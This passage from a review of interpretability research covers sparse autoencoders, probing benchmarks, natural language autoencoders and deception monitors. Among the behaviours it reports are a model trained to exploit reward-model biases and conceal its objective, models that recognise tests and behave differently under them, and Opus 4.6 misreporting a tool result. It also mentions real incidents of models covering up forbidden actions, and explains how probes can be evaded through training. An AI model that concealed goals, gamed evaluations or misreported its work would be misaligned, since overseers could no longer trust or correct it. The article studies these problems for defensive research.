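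Results on such a task are only indirect evidence of how well an SAE helps us understand a model. Suppose an SAE has found the feature that a model uses to choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A probe trained on thousands of labelled sentences might still detect plural subjects more accurately, because it was trained to do exactly that. This would not show that the model doesn't use the feature. An SAE adds no information to the activations and can only put the existing information into a more convenient form. Poor results therefore count against it mainly when that form should have helped. If it does well, that counts in its favour only when no simpler method does as well.

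### Probes under difficult conditions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which sparse autoencoders should help most. When labels are few or unreliable, an ordinary probe can fit chance patterns in the training data, and a probe restricted to a few meaningful autoencoder features should be less likely to. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and trained probes on one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

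The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the plain activations. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

To avoid choosing methods with hindsight, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The practitioner cannot use validation data to choose a method when its labels are corrupted or when the test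 data come from a different source, so in those two conditions the researchers compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
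| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with, for example, translated text or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows what went wrong. An SAE feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French test sentences because it was inactive on the French phrase. The feature responded mainly to English wording, although its description suggested that it represented a concept.

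Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probe used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues made the same change and tested it on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the baseline could also use every token, through a learned weighting. That fall amounts to only six or seven datasets, but it removed more than half of the apparent gain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared after a serious search for a strong baseline.

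SAEs were more helpful for finding faults in the data. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled. Logistic regression exposed the same errors, but the single feature was much more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels, presumably because the SAE was trained without them.

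### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on the practical task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this project and the study of 113 tasks, so the two studies are not fully independent.

They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's safety training. A harder test set used collections of prompts and jailbreaks that were not in the training data, along with harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

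An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the harder set. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the harder set, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. The SAEs also lost some of the relevant information altogether, since a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations had an AUC less than 0.003 lower on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the harder set.

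The baseline of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement, so the SAE probes could do little better than match it. The SAEs also contributed to the linear probe's success. A feature for question marks had revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and Smith and colleagues removed such clues before training either kind of probe. They offer several possible explanations for why the SAE probes still did worse, but the experiment cannot show which is right. Harmful intent may be a judgement that people make rather than a concept in the model, the SAEs may have missed the concept, or they may represent misleading clues just as well as the real signal.

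DeepMind's interpretability team then gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have been enough for that decision. They also cite other groups' failures in steering models and removing knowledge from them, known flaws in SAEs, and the fact that the successes were narrow, such as stopping a model from writing a particular kind of code. They kept SAEs as one tool among others, but concluded that the field had probably invested too much in them.

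### AxBench

One of the failures they cite comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods on both detection and steering. It takes concepts, 500 at a time, from the published descriptions of SAE features for two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Supervised methods receive 144 labelled texts per concept. The simplest, difference in means, finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

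In the steering test, the model answers an ordinary instruction while the researchers add a multiple of a method's direction to its activations. A language model then scores the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0. The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute, and ReFT-r1 is a new method by Wu and colleagues that learns one direction for both tasks.

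| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAEs' shortfall in detection came from descriptions that did not fit their features. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to pick the best feature for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This was still no better than counting words, but that result reflects the test as much as the SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained a concept, while Gemma wrote most of those that did not, so a detector could partly succeed by telling the two models' writing apart. Wu and colleagues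 limited this problem by having GPT-4o-mini also write some misleading texts, which use a related word in a different sense.

Poor descriptions are a less likely explanation for the steering results, since the better-chosen features steered no better. The linear probe steered even worse, although it was among the best detectors. A direction that separates two kinds of text therefore doesn't necessarily change what the model writes, as Marks and Tegmark had found with directions for truth. Prompting steered much better than the other methods, but it explains nothing about the model, and developers train chat models to follow instructions. The result is a reason not to steer with SAEs if a prompt will do, but it is weaker evidence about whether the features are real.

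*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal. It matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these features scored close to LoRA's AxBench result for that model (about 0.6) but below prompting. Randomly chosen features with their published descriptions again steered poorly, so the evidence that features can steer well applies only to carefully selected ones. The tags were also simpler concepts, since prompting scored higher on them than in AxBench too. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain the difference.

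Equal strength is hard to define. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, used SAE features to switch Llama-3.1-8B between "is" and "are". Their reference intervention succeeded on 175 of 304 inputs. They then recalculated the feature strengths by another method. The new version failed on 11 of those 175 inputs when both versions changed the activations by the same amount, but on none when both changed the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

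### The auditing game

Detection and steering both start from a concept someone has already named. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave teams a more open task, which was to find out what was wrong with a model. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 fictional biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

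Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to attribute a strange behaviour to the reward-model biases and list more than 90 per cent of them.

| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Succeeded | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Succeeded | 10 |
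| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data they received. A member of Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which SAE features were active. The top-activating examples of one feature came from the invented documents. Team 2 combined SAEs with prefill attacks, in which the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Team 3 used prefill attacks to make the model mention reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when a recurring fictional name led it to the same documents.

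The times do not show that SAEs made the work faster. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with SAEs, but they split it in two because one member, in New York, found the documents before most of the others, in California, had woken up. Team 1's time is therefore that of the quickest person in a larger group. Team 3 also needed fewer hours than Team 2. Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data, but Team 3 never used the weights, so access to the data seems to have made the difference between success and failure.

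Marks and colleagues later compared eight techniques, this time knowing the answer. They used a small separate model to search for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents was the 20th closest of millions. This search did not use the model under investigation, so the SAE may also have picked up only a resemblance between the sentence and the documents, rather than knowledge hidden in that model.

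The SAE also helped when the search was given a conversation showing one of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in a recipe. The search rarely found the documents, but features for reward-model biases were among the SAE's most active. Two of these features were active on more than 90 per cent of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even in ordinary conversations. This is better evidence that the SAE revealed something about the model. Only 83 features met that threshold, so an auditor could have read them all. The causal tests were less clear, because strengthening a bias feature sometimes made the biased behaviour less likely, and Marks and colleagues could not explain why.

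Some simple attacks also did well. One prefill made the model mention reward models or the training method based on them in 11 per cent of answers, although its training had included similar attacks. Asking it to continue a third-person text about the assistant's strange behaviour revealed key information in 11.4 per cent of attempts, while adding random noise to the activations did so in under 1 per cent.

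It is unclear whether investigators who did not know the answer would have thought of the prompts that worked. The game may also have been unrealistically easy, because the training data stated the hidden objective outright. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which others can use to repeat such comparisons.

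### Discovery without labels

Defenders of SAEs argue that the detection tests measured the wrong thing. A linear probe needs labelled examples, whereas SAEs are meant to suggest concepts for which nobody has labels. Sam Marks, who co-led the auditing game, commented on DeepMind's post that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find the model's features.

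A DeepMind researcher replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one implies that SAEs failed to find the right concepts. This follows if harmful intent is one of the model's own concepts, but another participant pointed out that the model might use a slightly different concept. An SAE that found that concept would score worse than a probe on the benchmark's labels, but could be better at predicting whether the model will refuse a request. None of the comparisons above tested this, although predicting the model's behaviour is closer to the purpose of an explanation than matching labels is.

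Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier of professions is trained on data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Nobody can tell from the labels whether the classifier uses profession or gender, but a person who reads the descriptions of its features can remove those about gender. Marks and others did this successfully. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, and Marks accepts that this suggests the task was easier than it had seemed. The argument still holds for cues that no list of words can capture, but it needs a successful example with such a cue.

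### Later designs and the benchmarks themselves

Newer SAEs might do better than those in the 2025 studies. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Whether researchers could detect a modest improvement depends on the benchmarks they use.

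In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He ran each measure five times on the same SAE, with different random seeds, to see how much the scores varied by chance. In the usual test of how well a single feature detects a concept, two scores have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Korznikov and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap, 0.03, between partly random and fully trained SAEs, although they averaged over several runs, which should make their results less noisy.

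Two measures had worse problems. The first removes the features linked to a misleading clue, such as gender, and checks whether a biased classifier improves. The second removes the features linked to one category and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training, so a barely trained SAE would have scored higher than a fully trained one. On artificial data with known features, the first measure tended to give higher scores to SAEs that had recovered those features less well. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures.

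These faults do little to weaken the negative results on probing. The most reliable of the six measures used the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, and Chanin did not examine AxBench or DeepMind's test. The audit does more to weaken claims that one SAE design improves on another. Chanin trained four versions of a recent design, differing in a single setting, three times each. On several measures, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

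## Use in auditing and monitoring frontier models

Benchmarks test interpretability methods on problems with known answers. A developer auditing a new model before release lacks these, so it must mainly check an explanation against other evidence. Most published examples of such audits come from developers, chiefly Anthropic, because outsiders cannot read the activations of a closed model such as Claude. The developers also decide which cases to publish.

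### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report Anthropic released with the model in September 2025, was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. Some of the tests put the model in invented situations, such as emails designed to tempt it into blackmail, and count how often it misbehaves. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. But Sonnet 4.5 was much better at recognising tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features that seemed to represent artificial or test-like situations were active while the model read the emails.

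A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic investigated whether this recognition affected behaviour. They computed a vector from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, then subtracted a multiple of it from the activations while the model took the tests. Misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this vector, which needed only one pair of prompts.

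The change in behaviour is evidence that the model uses whatever v represents, which a probe alone could not have shown. It is weaker evidence that v represents only the recognition of tests. Two prompts can also differ in tone or in how suspicious they seem, and a model that lost some of its general wariness might behave worse for that reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls ruling out side effects of the intervention a core difficulty. The 8 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because it depends on the strength of the steering, the vector only partly suppressed the recognition, and Anthropic had designed the situations to tempt the model.

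Another reading is that Sonnet 4.5 really behaved better than its predecessors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the model also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use, where it could not know it was being tested. Transformer adds that even with its recognition of tests suppressed, the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. The two readings are compatible, since the 0 per cent score could exaggerate a real improvement.

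In its report on a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's activations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Natural language autoencoders

Lindsey's team could build its vector because it already suspected that the model recognised tests. Auditors often start with only a strange transcript. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary language without a guiding question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, except that it compresses the activation into a few short paragraphs instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two language models made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation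 h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an estimate ĥ. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the reconstructor is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description of it directly, but they can measure how close ĥ is to h.

Training has two stages:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads passages that break off at a random point and writes down what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
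2. The verbaliser then writes new descriptions of many activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to the smallest error more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same pairs by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from readable text.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

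FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Neither stage rewards a description for being true. The two models might also have developed a private code that uses, say, the order of the paragraphs to carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by reordering the points in each description, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

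The first stage is a more serious reason for caution. It trains the verbaliser to write another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, so its descriptions can be expected to sound plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. In Lipton's terms, an NLA gives a text explanation, in which a second model describes the first. Its advantage over the systems he criticised is that the reconstruction error depends on the activation rather than on what people find convincing.

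### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the answer and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

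The descriptions led the auditors to guess that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. The auditors later found such examples in the training data. This is the best confirmation in the audit, because the auditors checked the guess against separate evidence and might have found no such examples. To prove that these examples caused the behaviour, they would still need to train a model without them.

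In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, but Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original question and outweighed the feature for the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of the arithmetic much better than it supports this judgement about intent.

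They also tested descriptions by editing them. The reconstructor turns the original and edited texts into activations, and the difference gives a steering direction. In one test, the instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it could not have worked just by promoting the words it contained. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. A similar edit to the plan for a rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", succeeded only about half the time.

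### Signs that a model recognises a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each token, and marked the transcript as "aware" if another model judged that any of the descriptions referred to a test. The method marked more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its own words. The method also marked two of 50 ordinary programming sessions with Anthropic staff, both of which were about designing evaluations.

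The rule marks a transcript if the judge flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so it is sensitive to rare errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, the rule would mark about 5 per cent of transcripts that contain no recognition (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate on programming sessions suggests that such errors are uncommon there, though 50 sessions are too few to measure a rate this small.

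The rate also rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests, and fell when they steered it the other way. This tests whether the verbaliser can read a direction that the researchers added to the activations, but it is weaker evidence of what the model represents without steering. The researchers also had another model rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

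These results leave open what "aware" means. Descriptions such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness, but a model could represent the style of GPQA, a well-known science test, without representing that it is being tested. A more realistic prompt would remove that style too. The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it detected that the model recognised the test less often than the model openly said so, and descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention this recognition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly a model believes anything.

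### Fluent but false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat while training improved reconstruction, as measured by FVE.

Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a single claim was true.

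All these checks concern the text, which anyone can read. The rules of thumb may not hold for claims that the model was "suspicious" or "planning to mislead", which nobody can check directly. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, objects that the verbaliser can invent the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor, and that no one can trace which part of an activation led to a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points, and recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses that other methods then test. A false description does little harm in that role, but would do much more if a company used it as its evidence that a model had no bad intentions.

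### A benchmark with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help an investigation, using the model from the 2025 auditing game. That model exploited biases in reward models and concealed that it did so. The investigators were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but gave no benefit to agents that could search only the pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" led almost straight to the invented documents. NLAs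 did not help agents list significantly more of the individual biases. SAEs did not reliably help in any set-up.

The set-up favoured NLAs in two ways. First, the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer never referred to reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The SAE used the same layer as the first NLA, so this choice does not explain why NLAs did better than SAEs. Second, the researchers extended an existing marking scheme to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, after deciding that the old scheme undervalued it. That change is reasonable but matters most for the method they were testing.

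NLAs take too much computation to run on everything a model does. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. For Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, the second stage of NLA training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Anthropic introduced a way to read activations that takes much less computation. An older method, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into a score for every token. The Jacobian lens, as described in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which the company commissioned, first multiplies the activation by a matrix J that estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the last layer. The highest-scoring words are supposed to name concepts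 that the model is working with, whether or not it is about to write them. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an intervention on these representations while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then answered a question with "Victor Hugo", a French author, but still continued the passage in good Spanish, so the words seem to matter for some uses of a fact and not for others. J is an average over many positions, and Anthropic reports that some add so much noise that discarding the worst groups makes the method more reliable. In an outside test, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These are small models from 2019, so the result casts more doubt on how widely the lens works than on what it found in Claude.

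### Probes as monitors

Linear probes need even less computation, because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on simple examples, such as answers given under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on a safety test. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

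That alarm would still be hard to use if deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in a hundred would flag real deception. A second, slower check could review the alarms, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes too weak to serve as a robust defence.

Companies already use probes to detect people misusing models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system at Anthropic that combines linear probes with separate classifier models and sends only suspicious conversations to the checks that need more computation. The whole system refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic and used about a fortieth of the computation of the version it was compared with. Google DeepMind has deployed misuse probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing designs performed badly when inputs went from short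 to long, and that handling long inputs required new designs.

Misuse is easier to detect than deception because people can read a request and label it as harmful. To label a response as deceptive, they have to know that the model represented the truth and meant to mislead. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack the examples they would need for a proper test. A model that lies on instruction or plays a part may not resemble one that deceives for its own ends, and an apparent lie may be an error. The rigged calculator illustrates the difficulty, since Opus 4.6 gave the right answer but misreported what the tool had returned. A detector may also learn the wrong cue. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of one that catches only explicit statements of an intention to lie, which would do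 well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Training that penalises whatever a probe detects can also make the probe ineffective, because the network may learn to represent the same thing in another way, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains.

### The laboratories change their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal. It was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. SAEs still left substantial errors in the activations they reconstructed, and backup components made causal interventions hard to interpret. Most existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter for safety, which involve large models, long written reasoning and many steps of action. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction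 error and sparsity of SAEs, but felt this had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful.

The team now chooses a test on current models that stands in for a larger safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first. The Sonnet 4.5 case is its main example. Such a test can still involve understanding the model. One suggestion is to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively. The team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not ask everyone to stop pursuing it. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking.

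Anthropic followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that, in a series of real incidents, models attacked outside systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what drove the models' decisions, and they cannot wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

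Defenders of the older aim reply that nobody can choose the most important research by predicting its uses. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The point is fair, but Newton and Darwin are famous successes, and many ambitious programmes without a clear use have failed. The argument is better support for funding some long-term work than for keeping such work as a laboratory's main goal.

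*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge every method against simple baselines on a practical task, the methods that score well will survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The Sonnet 4.5 case partly supports this. A vector from one pair of prompts was enough to show that a score of 0 per cent was misleading, but nobody can say exactly what the vector removed, so nobody knows what the 8 per cent measures.

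Cammarata disputes this pessimism. If most units already have readable roles, researchers can study networks directly, without the reconstruction errors of SAEs. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that this work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire. Readable units would weaken one of DeepMind's reasons for changing its aim, but they would not by themselves explain the long sequences of AI agent actions that Anthropic's investigators now have to account for.
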